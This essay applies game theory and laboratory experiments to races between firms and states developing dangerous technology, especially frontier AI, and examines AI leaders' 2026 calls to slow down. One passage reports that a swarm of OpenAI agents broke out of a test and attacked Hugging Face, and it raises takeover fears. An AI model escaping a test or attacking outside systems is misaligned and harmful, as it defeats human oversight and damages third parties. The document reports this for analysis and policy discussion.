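Suppose the winner gets the full value of its invention and the loser gets nothing. Research is free, improvements arrive once a year on average and add 1 on average, and the discount rate is 10 percent. These numbers are made up for illustration. A firm with no rival would wait until its invention was worth 10, when a year's interest on that value equals the average yearly improvement. If improvement sizes are exponentially distributed, so that small ones are more common than large ones, the threshold for a firm with a rival starts just below 10 and falls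 towards 0.91. At 0.91, a year of waiting still adds 1 on average, but the firm forgoes 0.09 in interest and risks losing the whole 0.91.

If each firm can see the other's invention, the race ends much sooner. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under some further conditions, it ends by the time the two inventions together are worth twice the long-run threshold, or 1.82 in the example. A firm that sees its rival getting close to patenting will patent first. The rival foresees this and plans to patent earlier still, and so on, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Secrecy disrupts this process because neither firm can tell when the other is close.

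The firms may benefit from this longer wait. If the loser's payoff doesn't depend on what the winner invented, two firms that shared their profits would wait even longer than secretive rivals do. Hopenhayn and Squintani also suggest that industrial espionage may help explain why firms have patented more since the mid-1980s. They don't test this directly, and they see it as adding to other explanations, such as changes in patent law.

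A larger reward for the winner doesn't always speed up the race. Stronger patents make a firm's current invention more valuable, but they also make it more worthwhile to wait for a better one. The incentive to wait is stronger when research is expensive compared with turning the invention into a product.

### A rival that may not exist

A firm may not even know whether it has a rival. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models two players who each get the same idea at a random, secret time and can move at any point after that. The first to move, at time t, gets a payoff L(t), which rises to a peak and then falls, and the other gets nothing. A player learns that it had a competitor only if the competitor moves first.

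Let F(t) be the probability that a given player has had the idea by date t. The equilibrium depends on the date at which

L′(t) / L(t) = F′(t) / (1 − F(t)).

The left side is the percentage gain from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the rate at which a rival who hasn't yet had the idea will get it. After this date the risk of losing outweighs the gain from waiting, so players move as soon as they have the idea. Players who get the idea earlier wait, then move during a window that closes on this date. Their moves are spread across the window so that every date in it is equally good for a player who has had the idea from the start.

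Suppose L(t) is 9 − (4 − t)² until year four, so moving is worth 0 in year one and peaks at 9 in year four. The table shows how the equilibrium changes with the average time it takes a player to get the idea.

| Average time to get the idea | Window opens (year) | Window closes (year) | Expected payoff with the idea from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 2.3 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
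| 6 months | 1.02 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

If each player knew that the other already had the idea, one of them would move in year one and neither would gain anything. Because they are unsure whether they have a rival, they keep some of the value that this competition would destroy. Players behave more as if they were alone when ideas are rarer, and the outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as ideas become more common. Each player would like its rival to think there is no competitor, but this gets harder over time because the rival knows that someone else is increasingly likely to have had the idea. *Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game* (2019) also studies players who are unsure whether they have a competitor, but with a payoff from moving that changes at random, and shows that there is an equilibrium in which they randomize the timing of their moves.

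### Two kinds of doubt

In earlier sections, doubt about a rival kept a race going, but here it slows one down. These results are consistent because the starting situations differ. In these preemption games, each player knows that its rival wants to move first. A player that also knew its rival was ready would expect to be beaten, so doubt makes it less afraid. In the assurance zone, two cautious firms that were certain of each other's caution could both wait, so doubt can only make them more afraid.

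In the running example, both kinds of doubt affect the probability that the rival will deploy. At a danger level of 0.35, firm A should wait if that probability is below about 20 percent. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be reckless or cautious, and that only a reckless B would deploy a working system. If A knows that B's system works, the probability is 50 percent, so A deploys. If A thinks B's system has only a 30 percent chance of being ready, the probability is 15 percent, so A waits.

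Revealing B's progress would be a mistake in this second case, because A would otherwise wait, and there is a 30 percent chance that it would learn B was ready and deploy. But if A had put the chance of B being ready at 60 percent, it would have deployed without knowing, and revealing B's progress would stop it whenever B was not ready. Whether revealing a rival's progress helps therefore depends on whether the firm would deploy without that information.

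Even when secrecy gives firms extra time, they may not use it well. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), two players can each pay to privately investigate whether a risky action would be a mistake. When they start out fairly optimistic, they investigate less and act sooner because they fear being preempted. A firm in a dangerous race could cut its safety testing for the same reason.

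### When does openness make a dangerous race safer?

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model the trade-off between speed and safety when two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each state has a research capability x, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The winner avoids a disaster with probability s. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s.

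Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. A safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing. State i wins with probability

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning. As m grows, the better-performing state's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

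Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are unknown to everyone, private (each state knows only its own), or public. The difference between private and public capabilities is easiest to see when the race is completely decisive and enmity is 1. By their formulas, a state with private information then chooses a safety level of half its own capability, x/2, regardless of its rival's. With public information, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

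Making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster when the race is close and lowers it when the leader is far ahead. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2. If capabilities are private, its safety level is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If they are public and the rival's capability is 1.0, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 if it is to win, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the rival's capability is only 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

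The next table averages over all possible capabilities in a completely decisive race, with a maximum capability of 1.6.

| Enmity | Risk if capabilities are unknown | Risk if private | Risk if public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 47% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 22% | 18% |

Public information is slightly more dangerous than private information when enmity is high, and slightly safer when enmity is low. Whether states know their own capabilities matters much more. A state that learns it is weak cuts corners to keep up, whereas a state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it needs to. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the race is always at least as safe when no state knows its own capability as when each state knows only its own. They accept that such ignorance is unrealistic, because states usually have some idea of what they can do.

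Openness looks safer when luck plays a larger part in the race. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones if the decisiveness parameter m is above 6, and safer if it is below 6. When the race is less decisive, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning by less. This matters most to states that know they are close, which cause most of the danger when capabilities are public. Roussel and colleagues repeat an older claim that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, but in these results that is true only when the race is decisive enough and the rivals care enough about losing.

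Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, but the United States couldn't see how many the Soviets had. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet lead was public and small. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which had been giving its programme low priority, launched one four months later.

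These cases show that both effects are plausible, but not how large either is. The missile race is also an imperfect example of private information. The states in the model know the true range of capabilities and draw the right conclusions from it, but American officials had badly overestimated the Soviet programme, partly because Soviet leaders wanted them to.

In the model, the risk of disaster is higher if the loser's technology can also cause one. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it invests less in safety. In the first row of the table, the risk when capabilities are unknown rises from 20 to 60 percent if the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety.

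The states in this model have to take part in the race and choose their safety levels only once. Openness can show a state how strong its rival is, but the state can't use it to check whether the rival has slowed down and then respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could play a different role if states could make agreements and adapt to each other's behaviour.

### Racing and pacing

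In September 2026, Amodei called for AI developers to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, asks when firms would do this out of self-interest. In its model, each of two firms can choose any development speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time, so a firm that has paused can start again. The safety threshold, the level of technology that is currently safe, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

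A disaster can occur only if at least one firm is above the safety threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard depends on how far the leader is above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

Racing means that both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, firms level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race on. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response to that plan.

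To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh convert the rising danger of a race into a single number. Let R be the value of racing forever for two firms that start level on the safety threshold, measured in multiples of current profit, and let r be the discount rate. The effective hazard is

λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β).

This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly R. In one of their examples, if we take the unit of time to be a decade, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 3.2 percentage points for each year of racing. The effective hazard is 9 percent a year. (The chance of a disaster within ten years is 80 percent.)

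The other values in this example are a discount rate r of 30 percent a year, α = 20 percent, β = 10 percent and g = 1/2. Pacing forever is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)], or 4.00 years of current profit. The table shows the results at different levels of danger.

| Effective hazard (per year) | Value of racing forever | Value of pacing forever | Which plans are equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 4.17 | 4.00 | Racing |
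| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | Racing and pacing |
| 15% | 2.86 | 4.00 | Pacing |

The lower cut-off is (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth each firm gives up if both slow from full speed to g. Here it is 5 percent. If the danger is below this cut-off, slowing isn't worth the lost growth, and no promise or threat can make the firms pace forever, because either could guarantee itself at least 4.17 by racing.

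The upper cut-off is (1 − g)α, or 10 percent. It is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own progress without slowing its rival's. The cut-off depends on a leader on the safety threshold whose rival is behind and will always race. By pacing for a while, the leader avoids all danger until the rival catches up. Above 10 percent, pacing is worthwhile for the leader, so racing in every situation can't be an equilibrium.

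These cut-offs resemble the two thresholds in the running example. Above the first, restraint is worthwhile if the rival also holds back, and above the second, it can be worthwhile even if the rival doesn't. Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs. If the hazard is constant above the safety threshold and g rises from 50 to 80 percent of full speed, they fall to 2 and 4 percent a year.

Firms may already be too far ahead of safety for a pause to be worthwhile to them. With a constant hazard of 9 percent a year, two firms that are level will pause under the pacing plan only if safety needs less than about 15 months to catch up. If it needs longer, they prefer to race on, because a pause would leave them exposed to the danger for all that time without any growth in profit.

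### What changes when firms can restart

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh could put a limit on the race because stopping was final, so a firm that stopped at the critical date could count on its rival to stop too. When pauses are reversible, a rival that sees a firm pause must consider that it may restart. Backward induction then has no starting point, because no decision is certain to be the last. Between the two cut-offs, both firms can race until disaster occurs, even though each sees everything the other does.

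On the other hand, a reversible pause is less risky to try. In the example with an effective hazard of 9 percent, suppose one firm is at the safety threshold and its rival will take two years to catch up if the leader slows to speed g. Racing on is worth 3.45 to the leader. Pacing is worth 3.70 if the rival also paces once it has caught up, and 3.40 if the rival keeps racing and the leader then resumes racing. The leader risks losing 0.05 for a chance to gain 0.25, so it should slow down unless it is at least 83 percent sure that its rival will race on.

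The ability to restart also lets firms threaten each other. Each firm can plan to pace as long as the other does and to race forever if either departs from the plan. The threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, because a firm whose rival is racing then does best by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under this condition the threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms always prefer joint pacing to joint racing. The result holds for a much wider range of profit functions than the example uses.

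Carrying out this threat hurts both firms. A firm that wrongly concluded that its rival had sped up could start the race that the threat was meant to prevent. The model leaves out such mistakes, which can have lasting effects, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky found in repeated conflicts.

Threats can also support arrangements more dangerous than pacing. When firms' profits grow fast enough relative to the hazard and the discount rate, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the safety threshold. Both earn more than by pacing, so even firms that cooperate perfectly may choose to accept some risk of disaster.

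### Progress behind closed doors

A threat to resume racing works only if firms can see when to carry it out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a case where a firm deploys its internal technology after a fixed lag L, and rivals cannot see the technology until then. Before deployment, the technology produces neither profit nor danger.

A firm that secretly speeds up can race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead because neither firm can develop faster than full speed. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead and the stronger the temptation to cheat. Between the two cut-offs, pacing is possible only if the lag is no longer than a critical value L*, at which cheating becomes as good as pacing. With the values above and a constant hazard, the formula gives these limits:

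| Hazard above the safety threshold (per year) | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Firms can sustain pacing despite longer periods of secrecy when the danger is greater, because a firm that cheats is also exposed to the danger it creates. Near the lower cut-off, where pacing is barely better than racing, even a short period of secrecy makes pacing unsustainable.

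The lags would probably have to be shorter if firms could benefit from a technology before deploying it. For example, a firm that used an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research could build a larger lead in the same time. The system might also be dangerous before its release, and the rival would then face a risk it didn't know about.

Secrecy helped the firms in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model because the first move ended the game. A firm that saw its rival getting close could only try to move first. Firms that choose their speed over many years can slow down or speed up in response to what they see. Each has a reason to keep pacing itself because it knows its rival will respond.

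Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps by letting an outside evaluator such as the research organization METR work inside the company. Such disclosure would shorten the lag and let firms pace at lower levels of danger. They might still race, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

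## What experiments show about preemption and stepwise reasoning

The models so far assume that players work out their best choices and expect their rivals to do the same. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption because the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows what each player has been told.

### Do people preempt their rivals?

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games*, had groups of three students watch the value of an investment change on a screen. It started at 50 and moved at random, rising on average, and the opportunity to invest could vanish at any moment. The first to invest got the current value minus a cost between 50 and 80 that only that player knew, and the other two got nothing. The students also played some rounds alone.

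In the 2008 version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues reported results from 72 students and 600 three-player contests. Students with rivals invested at a median value of about 66 or 67. Students playing alone invested at a median of 80 in one version of the game and 87 in another where waiting was more worthwhile. So a larger reward for waiting made lone players wait longer but had no detectable effect on players with rivals, as the theory predicts.

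The player with the lowest cost moved first about 80 percent of the time, and the player with the highest cost less than 5 percent. When the player with the middle cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs usually differed by only a few points.

The students seem to have reached this result with a simpler rule than the equilibrium strategy. In equilibrium, a player with a cost of 50 waits for a profit of up to 10, while one with a cost of 74 waits for at most 2. Many students seem to have aimed for about the same profit whatever their cost, although the evidence is less clear when choices are weighted by the money at stake. The best rule of this kind fell short of the equilibrium strategy's earnings by less than a cent per round. On average, the students moved slightly earlier than was best for them, and they moved even earlier in later rounds.

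This result supports the theory for the early part of a race, when each firm wants the prize, and the danger isn't yet a reason to hold back. The students also didn't need to reason much about their rivals, because they saw everyone's costs and choices after each round.

### Do people wait when they learn the news at different times?

In *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) turned Abreu and Brunnermeier's model of a bubble into a game for six players. An asset's price rose by 2 percent about every half second. At a random moment its true value stopped growing, and each player learned this after a random delay. The first three to sell got the price at which they sold, and the other three got the lower true value. The players were 192 students at Berkeley, most of whom played 45 rounds.

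The table shows results from the later rounds, in periods of about half a second.

| Longest delay in the news | Sales visible? | Length of bubble: predicted | Observed | Gap between first two sales: predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | No | 62 | 43 | 13 | 23 |
| 50 | No | 26 | 26 | 7 | 19 |
| 90 | Yes | 28 | 32 | 1 | 4 |

Students waited after hearing the news, and they waited longer when it spread more slowly. After adjusting for rounds that ended before a student had sold, the average wait was about 17 periods with the slower news and 11 with the faster. The theory predicted 23 and 5, so the difference was in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted.

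When sales were visible, the first sale set off a rush. The rush was a little slower than the theory predicts, and Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that mistakes were part of the reason. Students sold by moving the mouse over a box, so some sales were accidents, and the other students couldn't be sure that the first seller knew anything.

Some students also sold before they received any news, especially when the price had been rising for a long time. In the model, the length of the rise shouldn't matter, but these students may have wanted to lock in their gains.

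The rush is evidence that one public move can lead others to move very quickly. But these players were hurrying to sell before their rivals, so the closest parallel in a race is one firm's release prompting others to release. The rush is much weaker evidence about whether firms would stop together after a public accident.

### Do people carry out iterated dominance?

In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2013) designed a game that let them vary how many steps of reasoning a player needed. Three traders stand in line to buy an asset that everyone knows is worthless. A trader who refuses to buy keeps one euro. A trader who buys gets ten euros if the next trader also buys, and nothing otherwise. The first price is random and each later price is ten times the one before, so traders have to guess their place in line from the price they see.

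In most versions, the price has a known maximum. A trader who sees the maximum knows she is last, so buying is dominated. A trader who sees a tenth of the maximum can work out that anyone after her will refuse, so she should refuse too. A trader who sees a hundredth of it needs two steps to reach the same conclusion, and so on. If it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, nobody buys.

In the 2012 version of the paper, Moinas and Pouget reported results for 234 business students in Toulouse, each of whom played once. Of the 29 who could tell that they were last, three bought. Among those who could tell that they were not last, students bought more often if they needed three or more steps of reasoning to see that they should not buy than if they needed one or two. When the maximum price was a million, 92 percent of those who saw a price of 1 or 10 bought, although they could have worked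 out in five or six steps that they should not.

Perhaps most people stop following the reasoning after a step or two. But a trader who expects others to make mistakes can also have good reason to buy. If 3 in 29 traders buy at the maximum price, the trader just before them has about a 10.3 percent chance of getting ten euros. That is worth 1.03 euros on average, slightly more than the euro she would keep by refusing. If some traders in her position buy for this reason, buying becomes more attractive to the trader before her, so a few mistakes at the end of the chain can lead to a lot of buying at the start.

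Moinas and Pouget compared several models of the students' reasoning. Overall, a model in which people make mistakes and expect others to make them fit the students' choices better than one in which people reason for a limited number of steps and assume others reason for fewer. The limited-steps model fit better only in the simplest version of the game, where every trader could work out her exact place in line. Students also seem to have grouped together traders in different positions and expected average behaviour from all of them.

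These explanations have different consequences for a race. Explaining the argument could help firms that had failed to follow it, but it wouldn't help a firm that understood it and doubted that its rivals would act on it.

Students who played the game five times still speculated, and so did a group of executive MBA students with business experience.

### Does public information coordinate better than private?

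In the theory of global games, a game with several equilibria under common knowledge can have only one when players have slightly different private estimates. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) found in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* that this change in information affected people's behavior only slightly.

An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes the experiment in detail. It involved 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 15. Each chose between a sure payment and a risky option that paid Y if enough of the group also chose it, and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In the most common version, the risky option needed 8 of the 15 people when Y was 50 but only 4 when Y was 65. Some groups saw Y itself, while in others each student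 saw a private number within 10 of Y.

In a race, waiting is like the risky option, because it benefits a firm only if its rivals wait too. A student who chooses the risky option at lower values of Y is therefore like a firm that stops at lower levels of danger.

Almost everyone used a cut-off, taking the risk when the number they saw was high enough. The table shows the average cut-offs in the most common version.

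| Sure payment | Best cut-off for the group | Global-game prediction with private numbers | Observed, private numbers | Observed, public number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 50 | 66 | 57 | 53 |

With the lower sure payment, the global-game prediction for private numbers was almost exactly right. With the higher one, students took the risk at much lower numbers than predicted. Public information helped by lowering the cut-off about four points in both cases, but groups usually still fell short of the outcome that was best for everyone.

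Groups were no harder to predict when information was public, although the existence of several equilibria might suggest they would be. In 24 of 26 series of rounds with a public number, a clear line separated the values at which the risky option failed from those at which it succeeded. This was true of only 9 of 24 series with private numbers, partly because the private numbers contained random errors.

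Heinemann and colleagues argue that people choose this way because they reason only a few levels deep and are unsure what others will do. Telling everyone the same fact therefore may not give them common knowledge in the game-theoretic sense. Students who saw the public number acted roughly as if each of the others had a two-thirds chance of taking the risk. If each firm in the running example gave its rival a two-thirds chance of waiting, both would stop at a danger level of about 0.363. That is sooner than the 0.382 they would reach with even odds, but later than 1/3, the earliest point at which they could have stopped together. The researchers arrived at the two-thirds figure after seeing the data, so it may not hold in other games.

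Trust also seems to have carried over from one task to the next. When the sure payment was higher, students took the risk only at higher values of Y, where success needed fewer people, so coordinating was easier. Groups that started with this easier task later used cut-offs about five points lower in the harder task than groups that did the harder task first. Early success may have given them more confidence in each other.

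Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) later measured people's uncertainty about each other by finding the sure payment each participant valued as much as playing a coordination game. Overall behaviour was again fairly predictable, although no Nash equilibrium described it.

### A laboratory version of the AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played the part of companies in two-player races. In each round, a player advanced one step by choosing Safe development or one and a half steps by choosing Unsafe. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

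The winner could then lose all their points in a setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds would have had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

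They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A rival's Safe choice also made people more likely to switch to Safe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the estimated effect went the other way. Because each choice depends on everything that came before, these patterns don't establish causation.

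### Why a private setback is different

The setback in this game affects only the winner, and only the winner's own choices make it more likely. A player who is sure to lose therefore gains 1.4 points a round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk. When the maximum chance of a setback is 60 percent, each Unsafe choice by a player who is sure to win a nine-round race adds almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 points. So the rules give players who are far behind a reason to be less careful, even if they don't particularly fear falling behind.

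At every level of risk, the rules also reward a player for choosing Unsafe once while the other player stays with Safe. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. After allowing for the setback, this is worth about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 when it is 90 percent. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of the first threshold, above which a firm would rather wait if its rival waited, so its results can't show whether people would stop racing once the danger passed that point.

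If a disaster were shared, a player who was behind would now have something to lose by catching up recklessly. But a player with a reckless rival would be in danger anyway, so restraint could seem pointless, as in Tan's model. People might still tend to copy an Unsafe choice, though above the second threshold copying would be a mistake. This experiment gives no evidence on whether they would notice.

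### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on, had seven large language models play the game in races with two to five players. The researchers checked whether the models understood the game before interpreting their choices.

Models could often recall the rules well but still fail to track the state of the race or miscalculate the expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the required answer format could change their later choices, even under the same rules. A choice of Unsafe may therefore reflect an error about the model's position rather than a willingness to take risks.

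The models had no common strategy. Some chose Unsafe at similar overall rates but reacted quite differently to a rival's last move or to being behind. Adding more players had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models and prompts they tested, and they warn against treating the choices as a measure of model safety. The setback is still private, so we would learn little about a shared disaster even from a model that played perfectly.

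### How far can the unwinding argument rely on people?

The argument first requires players to avoid dominated actions, and most do. About 90 percent of the traders who knew they were last refused to buy. In the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, 92 percent of first-time players' strategies used a consistent cut-off and avoided dominated actions. But a mistake that costs a student one euro could ruin everyone in a race. If four firms should all hold back, but each has an independent 10 percent chance of deploying anyway, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one deploys.

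People are less reliable at the next step, acting on the belief that others will avoid dominated actions. This matters less when they can tolerate more doubt about what others will do. The bubble game leaves little room for doubt, because buying is worthwhile as soon as the next trader is more than 10 percent likely to buy. The four-firm chain leaves more, since even firm D, the one most willing to deploy, can tolerate about a 17 percent chance that each rival will deploy. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to whether the argument will work, because a long chain can hold if every firm has a wide margin, while one nearly indifferent firm can break even a short chain.

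It is hard to know how well results from students carry over to firms and states. The students in Toulouse earned an average of 3.35 euros from the game, and those in the preemption and clock games earned about 15 to 20 dollars. A firm deciding whether to release a dangerous system would have advisers, more time and a much stronger reason to get the answer right. These advantages should reduce simple mistakes, though the executive MBA students' results suggest that business experience alone doesn't remove doubts about other people.

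In other ways the students had an easier task than firms do. They knew the rules, the payoffs and usually the probabilities, while rival firms may disagree about all three. In most of the experiments the students could also learn over many rounds, whereas a firm may not survive its first mistake.

A closer test of the race would let one player's disaster wipe out everybody's earnings, and would raise the probability of disaster until players would move first only out of fear. Experimenters could then vary what players knew about each other and see when the players stopped.

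## Whether AI developers share common knowledge of the danger

In late 2026 the heads of the leading AI developers say in public that the technology is advancing too fast, but all of them are still building it. Each developer has to guess its rivals' payoffs from what they say and do. Whether the race can stop depends on whether the main players think the danger is past the first threshold, whether each believes that the others think so, and whether each could see a rival stop.

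### Is the danger past the first threshold?

The most direct evidence comes from Davos in January 2026, where Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they would stop if everyone else did. A firm past the first threshold has this preference. But they disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei thought AI could match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, while Hassabis gave human-level AI an even chance by the end of the decade. Firms that agree about which systems are too dangerous could still expect to reach them years apart.

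In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

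Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Dario Amodei within a day. According to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed to the right path forward. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

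These calls are weaker evidence about the first threshold than they seem, because a firm below it can also want everyone to slow down. In the running example, both firms want this at a danger level of 0.25. The chief executive of such a firm could sincerely call for a joint slowdown and then race ahead once it began. Pacing is also a smaller step than stopping, and Amodei says it doesn't mean halting training.

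Both Martin and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) call the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. But according to Martin, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, that assurance wouldn't help, because each lab would race anyway. If assurance is what the labs lack, they are in the assurance zone.

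AI developers disagree about the danger. When OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition to pace AI development in July, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said he was surprised the discussion was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*.

Governments are further from agreement. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that he also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". By early November, according to Reuters, Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A cautious leader in the assurance zone would set the same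 condition about China, but so would a leader who simply wanted to win.

China's president, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", Alberto writes, and the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both replies concern American motives, the subject of the second question, and give little evidence of how dangerous Chinese leaders think AI is.

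### What can talk prove?

The September statements were public, so they are common knowledge, but the beliefs behind them are not, because even a firm that intends to race has a reason to call for restraint.

Suppose the danger level is 0.35, where a firm can tolerate about a 20 percent chance that its rival will deploy. Firm A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is reckless, and it expects B to wait if B is cautious. Now B calls for restraint. If 90 percent of cautious firms would do this and 80 percent of reckless ones would too, the chance that B is reckless falls only to 28 percent, and A still deploys. (These percentages are invented.)

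With the same numbers, A would learn more from a refusal. If B declined to join the call, A's estimate of the chance that B was reckless would rise to 46 percent. Zuckerberg's disagreement may therefore have changed rivals' expectations more than Musk's three words did, although a firm can also refuse because it thinks the danger is small.

The firms calling for restraint may have other motives. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that large developers can absorb the cost of audits and embedded evaluators more easily than smaller competitors. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a strong reason not to slow down, regardless of what they said.

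A rival can also look at a developer's record, but the record may be mixed. In October the critic Nathan Calvin listed actions by Anthropic that looked like racing, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered by listing Anthropic's costly acts of restraint, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these acts were expensive. Amodei himself conceded that someone could find an ulterior motive for each.

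Employees have less to gain than their companies from misleading a rival. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that OpenAI and Anthropic backed, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The petition is good evidence that people inside rival companies share the worry and know that they share it, but most of these employees don't decide when to deploy.

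### What safety frameworks tell a rival

Developers also publish policies on how they will respond to each other. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

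| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon" | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |

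Neither promise covers a close race in which Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to doing so. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that when the company dropped its earlier pledge in February, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

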